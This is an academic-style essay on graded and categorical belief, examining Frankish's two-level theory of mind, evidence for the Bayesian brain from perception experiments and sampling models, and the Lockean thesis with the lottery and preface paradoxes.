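# Conscious Belief and the Bayesian Non-Conscious Mind: Human Belief and Belief in Language Models

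## Graded belief, categorical belief and the levels at which a mind is described

To believe something is to take it to be true. The word "belief" can mean either a state that a person has or lacks, or a degree of confidence. Philosophers who study knowledge and the mind have long asked how the two relate. The same question now arises for language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, because their internal states are graded and their output consists of sentences.

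Suppose Ana is packing for a weekend away. When a friend asks about the weather, she says, "It will rain." She packs an umbrella and her sunglasses, but leaves her heavy waterproof boots by the door, although she would want them on a wet day. Her answer includes no number and no "probably", but she packs as one would expect of somebody who thinks rain is more likely than not, but also that it might not rain.

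In *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief*, Frankish (2009) finds both graded and categorical belief throughout everyday talk about the mind. Sometimes people explain an action by how confident the agent was, which fits Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. At other times they cite what the agent simply believed and wanted, which fits the older practical syllogism: I want to stay dry, it will rain, an umbrella will keep me dry, so I will take one. Both explanations seem to account for the same action, and it is not obvious how both could be right.

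### Credence, Bayes' rule and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that a claim is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. A categorical belief has no degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists three all-or-nothing attitudes that a person can take to a claim: believing it, believing its negation, and suspending judgement. Categorical belief is also called "flat-out", "outright", "full" or "plain" belief, and graded belief is also called "partial" belief.

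The two kinds come with different standards of rationality. Formal theories of categorical belief usually require that a person's beliefs be consistent and include everything that follows from them, a demand no actual person meets. Credences should instead obey the rules of probability:

- No credence is lower than 0.
- A claim that is true in every possible case has credence 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

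So someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain should have a credence of 0.7 in no rain, and nobody should be more confident of rain and wind together than of rain.

Bayes' rule governs change. Write P(H) for the credence in a hypothesis H before some evidence E comes in (the prior), and P(H | E) for the credence in H given that evidence (the posterior). Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / ( P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) )

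Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow. At dusk the sky darkens. She thinks the probability of such a sky is 0.8 if it will rain and 0.2 if it won't; these are the likelihoods. In Bayes' theorem, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The denominator adds the probability of a dark sky and no rain, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, to make 0.38. Her new credence should be 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

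Expected value connects credences with choices. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about if one performs the act. Suppose packing the umbrella causes Ana 2 units of nuisance and saves her 5 units of discomfort if it rains. Its expected value is 5 × 0.3 − 2 = −0.5 before she sees the sky and 5 × 0.63 − 2 ≈ 1.2 afterwards, so she should pack it only once the sky has darkened. Suppose packing the boots causes 4 units of nuisance and saves a further 5 units of discomfort if it rains. Packing them has an expected value of about −0.8 at a credence of 0.63 and is justified only at a credence above 0.8, but a person who took rain as certain would pack both.

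A Bayesian system is one whose graded states follow the probability rules, change by Bayes' rule and guide choice by expected value, exactly or approximately. Ana doesn't need to do arithmetic to meet that definition. Toribio, in a review of Frankish's book on the subject, says that Frankish treats graded beliefs as subjective probabilities that consist in dispositions to behave in many different ways. On this view, "0.63" summarises how Ana would pack, bet and book tables across a range of situations. A single choice reveals much less. If she takes an umbrella but no boots, an observer can infer that her credence is between 0.4 and 0.8, but only if they already know how much she minds wet feet.

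### Whole persons and their parts

"Ana expects rain" describes Ana, while "Ana's visual system works out where the edges of the clouds are" describes something inside her. Daniel Dennett named this difference in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he separated explanations that concern people, and what they feel and do, from "sub-personal" explanations, which concern their brains and what happens in their nerves.

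Psychologists of the 1960s had begun to break a capacity such as seeing depth into simpler capacities and to assign each to a subsystem, which they described as discriminating, evaluating or remembering. Critics who drew on Wittgenstein and Ryle objected that words that apply to a whole person need not apply to a part, just as water is wet but hydrogen atoms are not. They also objected that an inner agent that judges depth would need another agent inside it to explain its judging, and so on without end. Dennett's replies, as Drayson describes them in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014), are that some parts behave enough like persons to justify the vocabulary, and that no regress arises if each subsystem is less intelligent than the one it helps to explain, until the simplest can be explained as mere mechanisms. Scholars disagree about when Dennett came to this view. According to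 *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), he rejected talk of judging subsystems in 1969 and had embraced it by 1978.

Later authors also disagree about what the distinction divides. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, holds that it divides explanations and leaves open what sorts of state there are. A personal explanation cites earlier events in somebody's mental life, as when Ana packs an umbrella because she came to expect rain. A subpersonal explanation accounts for a capacity through its components. Many philosophers hold that a belief is a functional state of some subsystem. If they are right, the two explanations refer to the same state, and the states themselves do not divide into personal and subpersonal.

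Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, takes Dennett to have made a stronger claim. The gas laws explain how a volume of gas behaves, and the behaviour of its molecules explains it again. She argues that a person's actions cannot be explained again in this way, because turning from her reasons to her nervous system changes the subject, and no account of the internal machinery will make her action intelligible. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a 2026 conference abstract, finds support for both readings in Dennett's book. His treatment of pain fits Hornsby's reading, but his treatment of reasons does not, because there he holds that a reason is a person's real reason only if an information-processing event with the same content helped to cause the action.

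A definition that takes no side in this dispute is best for the question of belief, and *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* offers one. A claim belongs to the personal level if anyone who understands it can see that it concerns a person's mental events or intentional actions, and to the subpersonal level if anyone who understands it can see that it concerns the person's parts or internal organisation. This definition also avoids a difficulty for Drayson, which is that the explanation "Paul can pick out flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones, and knows what bats look like" is clearly about Paul as a person but does not seem to cite any earlier event.

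The distinction between personal and subpersonal levels need not apply only to human beings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean simply an individual or a cognitive system, and will attribute personality traits to a rat or competence in language to an artificial system. *Beyond persons* (2008) also extends the distinction to non-rational animals and artificial agents.

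### Four contrasts

In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish divides beliefs into two strands. The first consists of beliefs that are non-conscious, graded, passively formed and non-verbal. The second consists of beliefs that are conscious, categorical, actively formed and often expressed in language. Frankish thinks the features in each strand go together, but that is part of what he has to show, since where a belief falls on one contrast need not determine where it falls on the others. The contrasts therefore need separate treatment: graded and categorical, non-conscious and conscious, non-linguistic and linguistic, subpersonal and personal.

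A bookmaker who thinks, in so many words, "that horse has one chance in four" seems to have a graded belief that is both conscious and verbal. (One might reply that she has a categorical belief about a probability. Even so, a number has entered her conscious thinking.)

Most people believe that oranges are not green, though few have ever had the thought. The encyclopedia uses this example to show that a person can hold a belief without reflecting on it, since someone asked for only green fruit will pass over the oranges. This belief is non-conscious, and it does not seem to be graded.

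People can use language without being conscious of the rules they follow, and they can think consciously without using language. English speakers say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house", although most could not state the rule and do not know that they follow one. Someone looking round a new flat may consciously picture the sofa against the far wall and see that it will not fit, without putting the thought into words.

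A subpersonal state, which belongs to a part of a person rather than the whole person, can be all-or-nothing. On one standard explanation of how children learn to speak, they have an internal grammar, information that they cannot report or reason from, and a given rule is either in that grammar or absent from it. A subpersonal explanation can also concern something conscious, such as silently repeating a telephone number. Psychologists explain this by the phonological loop, a component of working memory that stores and rehearses speech-like sounds.

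A belief is "conscious" here if it occurs in explicit thought, very often as a sentence in inner speech. This fairly thin definition leaves open whether anything is felt when the sentence occurs, and whether a system could have explicit thoughts and feel nothing.

A state can be non-conscious without being subpersonal. Freud's patients had unconscious wishes, but the wishes were still theirs, and Freud explained what they did by what they wanted, as we ordinarily explain people's actions. Stephen Stich's term "subdoxastic" better fits the states that people often have in mind when they say "subpersonal". A subdoxastic state is cut off from a person's beliefs, so that the person can neither think about its content nor use it in speech or reasoning. The usual example is the early stages of vision, which turn differences in light into edges and surfaces. Ana's expectation of rain is not subdoxastic.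 She may never have put a likelihood into words, but the expectation combines with her dislike of wet feet and of heavy bags to determine what she packs.

In 2004, Frankish explicitly treats non-conscious beliefs as beliefs of the person, and he allows for a further "sub-mind" of subpersonal processes underneath them. He may not have kept to this, since the encyclopedia cites a 2009 paper of his for the claim that fast, unconscious processing belongs to the subpersonal level and only slow, conscious reasoning belongs to the person. The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence, because an experiment which finds that the visual system weighs its inputs by Bayes' rule is a finding about a part of the person, and a further argument is needed to show what the person believes. Some also doubt the personal level itself. *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* maintains that cognitive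 science, taken at face value, does not commit us to a distinct level at which persons appear.

### The argument

Most theories of mind assume that "belief" names one kind of state, which may be conscious or non-conscious, active or dormant. Frankish rejects the assumption. In *Divisions in folk psychology*, the second chapter of *Mind and Supermind*, he concedes that the contrasts do not by themselves refute it, since a defender can explain them away. His case rests on whether a theory with two levels makes better sense of them. It comes down to five premises:

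1. Non-conscious belief is graded and roughly Bayesian.
2. Conscious belief, the kind that people express in language, is categorical.
3. Categorical belief is not just high credence.
4. Categorical belief nonetheless makes a difference to what people do.
5. A policy of using a proposition as a premise in one's explicit reasoning fits this description of categorical belief, and graded states are enough for having such a policy and following it.

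So the non-conscious mind can realise the conscious one. That is, it can give rise to the conscious mind's states by being arranged in the right way, as a running machine gives rise to a program.

The argument responds to what Frankish calls the Bayesian challenge. If Ana's credences and values already determine that she packs the umbrella and leaves the boots, her plain belief that it will rain seems to have no further role in her action. One response is to deny that the plain belief is anything beyond her credences. On the Lockean thesis, to believe something categorically is to have a credence in it above some threshold, so Ana's "It will rain" roughly reports a credence that was already guiding her. The third premise rules out this response, and the fourth rules out the opposite view, that categorical belief is real but has no effect on action.

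The fifth premise has to reconcile the other four. Suppose that after telling her friend it will rain, Ana reasons aloud that the picnic is off, so they need a restaurant, so somebody should book one. She takes "it will rain" as given and assigns it no probability. Frankish proposes that believing it categorically consists in a commitment to reason in this way, and that she makes and keeps the commitment because her graded, non-conscious beliefs and desires favour doing so. On his account, the categorical belief affects her actions through those graded states and does not compete with them.

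Showing that there are two kinds of belief would not show that one is built out of the other. *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) accepts both kinds, based on work in cognitive psychology, but concludes that neither is more fundamental, which is incompatible with that claim. Hornsby's view is less of an obstacle than it may look, because she objects to explaining persons through their parts, whereas Frankish, at least in 2004, explains one set of a person's attitudes through another set of the same person's attitudes.

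The conclusion is only that the non-conscious mind can realise the conscious one. As Frankish says, whether human minds work this way is an empirical question, but in *Mind and Supermind* he sets experimental evidence aside and argues from reflection on everyday explanations of behaviour. The lack of experimental evidence is most serious for the first premise, because everyday explanations offer little guidance on whether non-conscious belief follows the rules of probability.

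## Whether the non-conscious mind is Bayesian

The first premise of Frankish's argument holds that non-conscious belief comes in degrees and roughly follows the rules of probability. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested a related idea since the 1990s under the name "Bayesian brain". Rahnev, in *The Bayesian brain*, complains that the phrase has no agreed definition. He separates an "as if" view, on which the brain's computations merely look Bayesian from outside, from a "realist" view, on which the brain contains a prior, a likelihood function and a model of how the world produces its internal responses, and literally carries out the computations that Bayes' theorem requires. The realist view combines two ideas that can come apart, because a mind might follow a procedure that approximates Bayes' rule although none of its states stands for a probability. That leaves three claims,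 which need different evidence:

- The as-if claim is that a creature behaves as a Bayesian system would. Behaviour is enough to support it, provided that the match holds across many conditions.
- The algorithm claim is that the creature's internal processing follows a procedure that approximates Bayes' rule. Good performance does not establish this, since different procedures can give the same answers. Characteristic errors are more useful, because they can distinguish one procedure from another.
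- The representation claim is that some neural states stand for probabilities. This needs recordings from neurons, and a reason to think that later processing uses the probabilities in that form.

A creature that had stored the best response to every situation it would ever meet would satisfy the as-if claim but not the other two.

### Combining sight and touch

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which two senses measure the same thing. Suppose Ana looks at a raised ridge while gripping it between finger and thumb. Sight gives a height of 50 mm with a variance of 4, and touch gives 54 mm with a variance of 12. (The variance measures how widely a sense's estimates of the same ridge would scatter if she tried again and again.) The reliability of each sense is 1 divided by its variance, and its weight is its share of the total reliability:

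weight of sight = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

weight of touch = (1/12) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.25

combined estimate = 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 54 = 51 mm

combined variance = (4 × 12) / (4 + 12) = 3

The combined estimate is more reliable than sight alone, even though touch is three times as variable as sight.

These weights follow from Bayes' rule if the errors of the two senses are independent and bell-shaped (Gaussian), and if all heights were equally probable beforehand. For any candidate height h, the likelihood of what Ana sees is proportional to exp(−(h − 50)²/8), and the likelihood of what she feels is proportional to exp(−(h − 54)²/24). Their product is proportional to exp(−(h − 51)²/6), a Gaussian curve with a mean of 51 and a variance of 3. A prior that favoured some heights would enter the calculation as a third sense would. If Ana expected ridges of about 57 mm, with a variance of 12,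 her estimate would rise to 52.2 mm and its variance would fall to 2.4.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way in a 2002 experiment. Rahnev and Denison (2018) treat it as a classic in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*. Four people judged the heights of ridges that averaged 55 mm. They saw each ridge as a three-dimensional image in a mirror, which hid their hand, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the index finger and thumb. At first they used one sense at a time and said which of two ridges was taller. Ernst and Banks used their answers to calculate a threshold for each sense, roughly the height difference a person needs to pick the taller ridge 84 per cent of the time. The threshold for touch was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height. For sight it was 4 per cent when the image was clear and 20 per cent when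 the experimenters added the most visual noise.

Since a threshold is proportional to the square root of the variance, these figures predict a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest one. When the participants used both senses together, the height they saw differed on some trials from the height they felt by 3 or 6 mm, though none of them noticed. With the predicted weights, a ridge that looked 52 mm tall and felt 58 mm tall should seem as tall as an ordinary ridge of about 53 mm when the image is clear, and about 57 mm when it is noisiest. The weights for sight that Ernst and Banks measured fell as the noise increased, much as predicted, and the thresholds for the two senses together were also close to the predictions.

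This strongly supports the as-if claim about one task. Every number in the prediction came from the single-sense trials, so the experimenters could not adjust the numbers to fit the result. Because the noise also varied randomly from trial to trial, a fixed habit of trusting one's eyes could not explain the shifting weights. Something in the participants must have adjusted to the quality of each image within the second it lasted.

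The brain need not have calculated a variance, as Ernst and Banks point out. Suppose one population of neurons responds to seen height and another to felt height, and each neuron responds most to its own preferred height. If the two patterns of activity are multiplied together, the peak of the product lies nearer to the sharper pattern. A noisy image spreads out the visual pattern, so the peak moves towards the felt height. Ernst and Banks also assumed a flat prior, so their experiment tested how people weigh two pieces of evidence and left open how they combine evidence with what they already expect.

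### Whether success is evidence of Bayesian machinery

Rescorla goes further in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*. He holds that when a Bayesian model explains some mental activity well, we have good reason to think that it describes real mental states and processes, at least approximately. This is scientific realism applied to psychology. The ridge experiment makes it appealing, because it is hard to see how the weights could follow the noise so closely if nothing inside the participants kept track of it. But a participant could have a state that tracks noise without having a prior, a likelihood and a posterior. Rescorla also leaves credence undefined, as he says Bayesian cognitive scientists do, so his realism does not by itself show that a "credence" in a model of vision is the same kind of state as Ana's confidence that it will rain.

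In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) name Rescorla among the philosophers they oppose. They recommend agnosticism or scepticism about whatever Bayesian models posit beyond what we can observe, and would treat the models as instruments. They criticise what they call the argument from uncertainty. According to this argument, living things have to act on sparse, noisy and ambiguous information, and Bayesian theory is the best account of how to handle uncertainty, so it is also the best way to explain how living things handle it. They accept that living things face uncertainty but deny that anyone has shown Bayesian theory to be the best way of handling it.

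Colombo and colleagues list five alternatives to the Bayesian approach that researchers have developed. One is imprecise probability, which replaces a single credence with a range. Another is the Dempster-Shafer framework, in which evidence can support rain to degree 0.6 without supporting "no rain" to degree 0.4, because some of the support may go to neither. Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than these rivals, and that the evidence does not clearly favour it. They attribute part of its popularity to the many ready-made tools available from statistics and machine learning.

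Their objection weakens the general claim that the brain is Bayesian more than it does a particular model whose numbers came from separate measurements, because any rival to that model would have to yield the same weights for sight and touch. It also weakens Frankish's argument only slightly. If Ana's confidence in rain covered a range from 0.5 to 0.7, her non-conscious belief would still come in degrees, and the first premise would need only a small change.

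### Suboptimal decisions and the Bayesian replies

Other experiments support the as-if claim less well. Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight classes of perceptual task and found departures from optimal performance in nearly all of them. They define optimal performance as the best decisions available to someone who has noisy senses but adopts the probabilities and rewards set by the experimenter. In data that they re-analysed, 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the participant significantly favoured one answer. Averaging across people can hide these biases, because one person's bias towards "clockwise" cancels another's towards "anticlockwise".

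People also sometimes combine cues suboptimally. In a 2003 study by Battaglia and colleagues, people locating something by sight and sound relied on sight more than its reliability warranted. In several other experiments, people did no better with two cues than with one. Children combine cues suboptimally until they are about ten. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers under-report such results because they usually set out to find optimal performance.

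Confidence is especially relevant to graded belief. An ideal observer's confidence in an answer would match the probability that the answer is right, given the evidence. Maniscalco and Lau estimated in 2012 that their participants lost about 23 per cent of the available information when they rated their confidence, although some later studies found almost no loss. In other experiments that Rahnev and Denison cite, most people's ratings fitted a simpler rule that took account of uncertainty without calculating the probability of being right.

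A defender of the Bayesian approach can reply that a poor decision can still be Bayesian. Someone with a mistaken prior can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still go wrong. For example, faint moving patterns look slower than they are. In 2002, Weiss and colleagues explained such misperceptions by a prior that most things move slowly or not at all, which has more influence when a pattern is faint because the evidence of its speed is weak. Later experiments have challenged this explanation. People may also care about saving time or effort, which the experimenter's scoring ignores. And if sight and touch disagree widely, they may be responding to different objects, in which case a Bayesian system should stop averaging them. But this last reply explains few of the failures, because most of the misweighting appeared even when the cues gave similar estimates.

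These replies are too easy to make. Rahnev and Denison cite a theorem of decision theory that for any likelihood, cost function and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal. If a modeller may choose the prior after seeing the data, no behaviour could count against the as-if claim. Rahnev and Denison conclude that researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal and should test the prior, the likelihood, the costs and the decision rule separately. An explanation that introduces a new prior for each new illusion falls well short of this standard, but the ridge experiment came close to it by measuring the reliability of each sense on its own.

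### Sampling in place of calculation

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2016 that the brain is Bayesian but does not calculate with probabilities. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* describes the hypothesis that the brain approximates probabilistic calculation by drawing samples from memory or mental simulation. To judge how likely rain is under a dark sky, Ana would recall or imagine a few dark skies and note how many were followed by rain. Her judgements would obey the laws of probability if she could draw unlimited samples, but with only a few they would go wrong in predictable ways.

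Small samples are a poor guide to extreme probabilities, and a sensible sampler would allow for that. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* gives the formula for one version of the theory, the Bayesian sampler. If the event occurs in M of N samples, the estimate is:

(M + β) / (N + 2β)

β is a positive number that reflects a prior belief about which probabilities are likely, and a larger β moves the estimate closer to 0.5. If β is 1 and Ana imagines two evenings, with rain after both, her estimate is 3/4. The raw proportion would be 1, meaning certainty.

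The same correction can produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.1 and that of rain with wind is 0.08. Ana draws ten samples for rain but only five for rain with wind, because the combination is harder to imagine. On average she will estimate rain at (1 + 1)/12, or about 0.17, and rain with wind at (0.4 + 1)/7, or 0.2. Her estimates break the rules of probability, although each is a reasonable response to her samples. *Noise in Cognition* similarly attributes anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary starting value on a later estimate, to short runs of samples staying close to where they began. *The samplr package* reports that people give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples, a pattern that sampling algorithms also reproduce.

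The claim about the mind's algorithm needs evidence such as predictions about specific errors. The sampling theory makes such predictions, so it supports the claim better than an appeal to optimal performance does, but it doesn't yet prove it. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* claims only that the Bayesian sampler is sufficient to reproduce its results, so other mechanisms might also produce them.

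Whether a sampling brain represents probabilities depends partly on what "represent" means. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, says that it represents them implicitly. On his view, a person's subjective probability for an event is roughly the proportion of times her internal model of the world would produce that event if she sampled from it. If that proportion is 0.63, she has a propensity of that strength, even though no state in her head stands for the number.

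### Looking for probabilities in neurons

Direct evidence for the representation claim is scarce. Rahnev wrote in 2019 that there was none, and recent work has mostly clarified what would count as evidence. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) trained small artificial neural networks on several tasks, including a version of cue combination. In that task, a network received signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons and learned to estimate the single quantity underlying both groups' signals, whose strength varied from trial to trial. Kalburge and Lengyel then trained probes, which are separate networks that try to read information from the first network's internal activity.

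To count as representing the posterior, a network's activity had to contain it and to have discarded details of the input that make no difference to it. Without the second condition, a network that merely copied its input would pass, because a powerful enough probe could do the Bayesian calculation itself. The trained networks failed the second condition. They had learned to perform well by recoding their inputs, without forming compact representations of probability. The networks were simple and artificial, so the result provides little direct evidence about brains. But it shows that a system can perform this kind of task well without satisfying the representation claim, at least on a demanding definition of representation.

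Researchers have not yet settled which probabilities to look for in real neurons. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) describes two possibilities. Neurons early in the visual system might encode the likelihood, with later areas supplying the prior, or they might already encode the posterior. To find out, an experimenter could show an animal the same tilted pattern in two settings, one where most patterns are near vertical and one where most are not. The neurons should respond alike in both settings if they encode the likelihood and differently if they encode the posterior. The settings must differ enough to change the animal's expectations but overlap enough to have patterns in common. Kuo and Walker offer a way to calculate the best compromise, which they tested on simulated neurons. They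 report that experiments with a single setting cannot distinguish the two possibilities, and that nobody has yet run an experiment aimed directly at the question.

### From perception to a person's beliefs

Most of this evidence concerns perception and movement, and so only parts of a person. Some of the states involved are clearly subdoxastic, meaning that they are cut off from the person's beliefs. Participants in the ridge experiment did not notice that their eyes and hands disagreed, and the ridge presumably looked to them as if it had a single height, not a range of possible heights. Hillis and colleagues found in 2002 that people who saw two visual cues to the slant of a surface could not recover the estimate that either cue would have given alone. Perception can even contradict belief. In a well-known illusion, two squares on a checkerboard reflect the same amount of light, but one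 looks brighter even to people who know that the squares match.

Applying the argument from uncertainty to beliefs about the weather doesn't avoid the weakness that Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann identified. The argument would be that forming these beliefs, like perceiving, requires drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence, so the mind probably does both in the same way.

Studies of everyday judgement provide better support. Icard describes work by Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), who asked people to predict how long somebody would live, given the person's current age. A good prediction adds decades for a child of ten and only a few years for somebody of 92. People were good at such problems, and their answers reflected subtle differences in how the predicted quantities were distributed. Icard also observes that our expectations about a room change readily as we learn more about it. A lamp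 and a window make a chair more likely and a stove less likely, and a sink might reverse the order. Such expectations draw on a person's general knowledge and are available for any purpose she has, so they are much better candidates for belief than the early stages of vision.

People give these predictions in words or numbers when asked, so conscious thought may influence their answers. Frankish could dismiss the conjunction fallacy as a mistake of conscious reasoning that reveals nothing about basic belief, his term for the graded, non-conscious kind. But he would then need an independent reason to think that accurate predictions come from the non-conscious mind before he could count them in favour of the first premise. People make these predictions quickly, without working anything out, which is a reason to think so, but not a decisive one.

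Of the three claims, the premise seems to need only the as-if claim, because Frankish treats basic beliefs as dispositions to behave. Icard notes that theories that define subjective probability by a person's preferences or betting odds let us ascribe probabilities to anyone whose choices have the right pattern, whatever is happening inside. The premise could therefore still hold even if neurons encode no probabilities. If the sampling theory is correct, it would explain where the dispositions come from.

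The as-if claim must then hold for all of Ana's choices, not just her judgements of height. A single set of credences and values has to fit what she packs, which bets she accepts and whether she books a restaurant. Some studies suggest that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of expected values fits that pattern, though Rahnev and Denison note that these findings are controversial. A fit can also be too easy to find, because different combinations of credences and values can explain the same choice. The remedy is to test predictions, as Ernst and Banks did, by estimating her credences from some choices and her values from others, then predicting a choice that wasn't used for either estimate.

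Even a successful prediction might not be enough for Frankish, who says that Ana commits herself to a premise because her graded beliefs and desires favour doing so. If her credence of 0.63 only summarises how she would behave, it may not explain why she behaves that way. Frankish could reply that dispositions do explain behaviour, as a glass's fragility explains why it breaks. But fragility explains the breakage largely because we assume that something about the structure of the glass underlies it. If we make the same kind of assumption about Ana, we move back towards the algorithm claim, for which there is less evidence.

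## Why a high probability is not the same as a belief

Suppose that Ana's non-conscious beliefs come in degrees, or credences, that roughly follow the rules of probability. Her plain belief that it will rain might then just be a high enough credence. Frankish's third premise denies this, and his fourth adds that the plain belief makes a difference to what she does. These premises are in tension, because the more clearly plain belief differs from credence, the harder it is to see what it contributes to Ana's actions when her credences already guide them.

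### The Lockean thesis

Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, trace the Lockean thesis to John Locke and credit Richard Foley with developing it. Foley used the name for a claim about rationality, that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. This claim follows from another version of the thesis, that believing something is the same as being sufficiently confident of it. Frankish rejects this second version in his third premise.

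Foley's case rests largely on simplicity. If belief is high confidence, a theory of rational confidence is also a theory of rational belief, and nobody has to explain how two separate kinds of state stay aligned. This view also explains why growing evidence eventually turns a doubter into a believer. Nobody can say exactly where the threshold for belief lies, but "believe" seems to be vague in the same way as "tall".

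The threshold cannot be very low. Ana's credence in rain is 0.63, so her "It will rain" expresses a belief only if the threshold is below 0.63. But with a threshold of 0.6, she would also believe three claims about a fair die that cannot all be true: that it will not land on one or two, that it will not land on three or four, and that it will not land on five or six. Each has a probability of two thirds.

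### The lottery and the preface

A threshold of 0.99 rules out those beliefs about the die, but Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 brings the difficulty back. Suppose that a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Four assumptions, each of which looks reasonable, then lead to trouble:

- Threshold: to believe a claim is to have a credence above 0.99 in it.
- Probability: Ana's credence that any given ticket will lose should be 0.999.
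- Conjunction: if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe both together.
- Consistency: it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

The threshold and probability assumptions imply that Ana rationally believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through all 1,000. The conjunction assumption, applied repeatedly, implies that she may rationally believe that every ticket will lose. But she is certain that one will win, so she may rationally believe a contradiction. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent this, because the same argument works with a bigger lottery. For a threshold of 0.9999, 20,000 tickets are enough.

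Kyburg and Foley give up conjunction. On their solution, Ana may believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win, but she may not combine these beliefs. This is because her credence that tickets 1 to 9 will all lose is 0.991, which is above the threshold, while her credence that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose is 0.99, which is not. So she believes that the first nine will lose, and believes that the tenth will lose, without believing that the first ten will lose.

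This is a serious drawback, because most arguments combine beliefs. Wedgwood (2012) holds in *Outright Belief* that part of the role of categorical belief is to be "deductively cogent". If someone deduces a conclusion from several of her beliefs, she should either accept the conclusion or give up one of those beliefs, and her beliefs as a whole should be consistent. He reports that the great majority of philosophers who have written on the question agree, though David Christensen and Scott Sturgeon, among others, do not.

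A different solution gives up the threshold. On this view, Ana does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, only that it very probably will. This fits how people talk. Few ticket holders say flatly before the draw that their ticket will lose, but someone who reads a football result in the newspaper will state the score flatly, although newspapers may well misprint more than one score in a thousand. If they do, a reader who also holds a ticket believes the reported score but does not believe that her ticket will lose, even though her credence that it will lose is higher.

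The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is harder to solve in this way. A historian writes a book containing 200 independent claims. She has checked each one and has a credence of 0.99 in it. Her credence that all 200 are true should be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 0.13, so in the preface she admits that the book probably contains a mistake. With a threshold of 0.85, she believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes neither that the whole book is correct nor that it contains a mistake, but if the book had 300 such claims, her credence in a mistake would be just over 0.95 as well.

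It is implausible that the historian has no belief about the claims in her own book, because she asserts them sincerely and Wedgwood treats sincere assertion as a mark of categorical belief. Someone who wants to keep both conjunction and consistency could say that she believes each claim, but believes only that the book very probably contains a mistake, not that it does. Conjunction would then commit her to believing that the book is free of mistakes, which seems absurdly immodest. A more attractive option is to weaken consistency so that it forbids conflict among a few closely related beliefs but allows conflict spread over hundreds.

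The paradoxes do not refute the Lockean thesis, since Foley can consistently reject conjunction. The comparison between the ticket and the football score is better evidence for Frankish's third premise, because it suggests that no probability threshold separates beliefs from non-beliefs. This evidence depends on what "believe" means. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, discusses an argument by Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre that ordinary belief is weak. A television pundit may say "I think Tranmere will win" merely because Tranmere have a slightly better chance than any other team, even if that chance is very small because the tournament is large. Weatherson sets this use of "think" aside and reserves "belief" for the attitude that amounts to knowledge when all goes well. The pundit would not plan on the assumption that Tranmere will win, and planning on an assumption is the feature that matters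 for Frankish too.

### The Bayesian challenge

If belief and high credence are different, they can give conflicting advice. Suppose that Ana finds a mushroom and has a credence of 0.98 that it is edible. Eating it will gain her 1 unit of value if it is edible and cost her 1,000 units if it is not. Leaving it will gain and cost her nothing. The expected value of eating it is:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −19.02

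So she should leave it. But suppose she also believes outright that the mushroom is edible. Eating an edible mushroom is better than leaving it, so if she reasons from that belief, she will eat it.

Mark Kaplan and Patrick Maher raised the general problem in the 1990s. If Ana's plain belief favours a different act from the one her credences and desires favour, she should ignore it, and if it favours the same act, she does not need it. With a credence of 0.9995, for example, eating the mushroom would have an expected value of about 0.5, so she could see that it was worth eating without any plain belief.

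Setting a higher threshold for belief does not remove the conflict. Eating this mushroom is worthwhile only if Ana's credence that it is edible is above about 0.999, and a worse poison would require a higher credence still. A Lockean can at least reply that Ana's credence is her only guide to action. On this view, "it is edible" roughly describes that credence, and she should not reason from the description when the details matter. Someone who accepts Frankish's third premise cannot give this reply.

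### Doing without categorical belief

Richard Jeffrey responded by rejecting the notion of outright belief. Wedgwood counts him and Maher among the philosophers who hold that outright beliefs do not, strictly speaking, exist. On this view, both paradoxes disappear because the ticket holder and the historian have only credences, and those credences are coherent.

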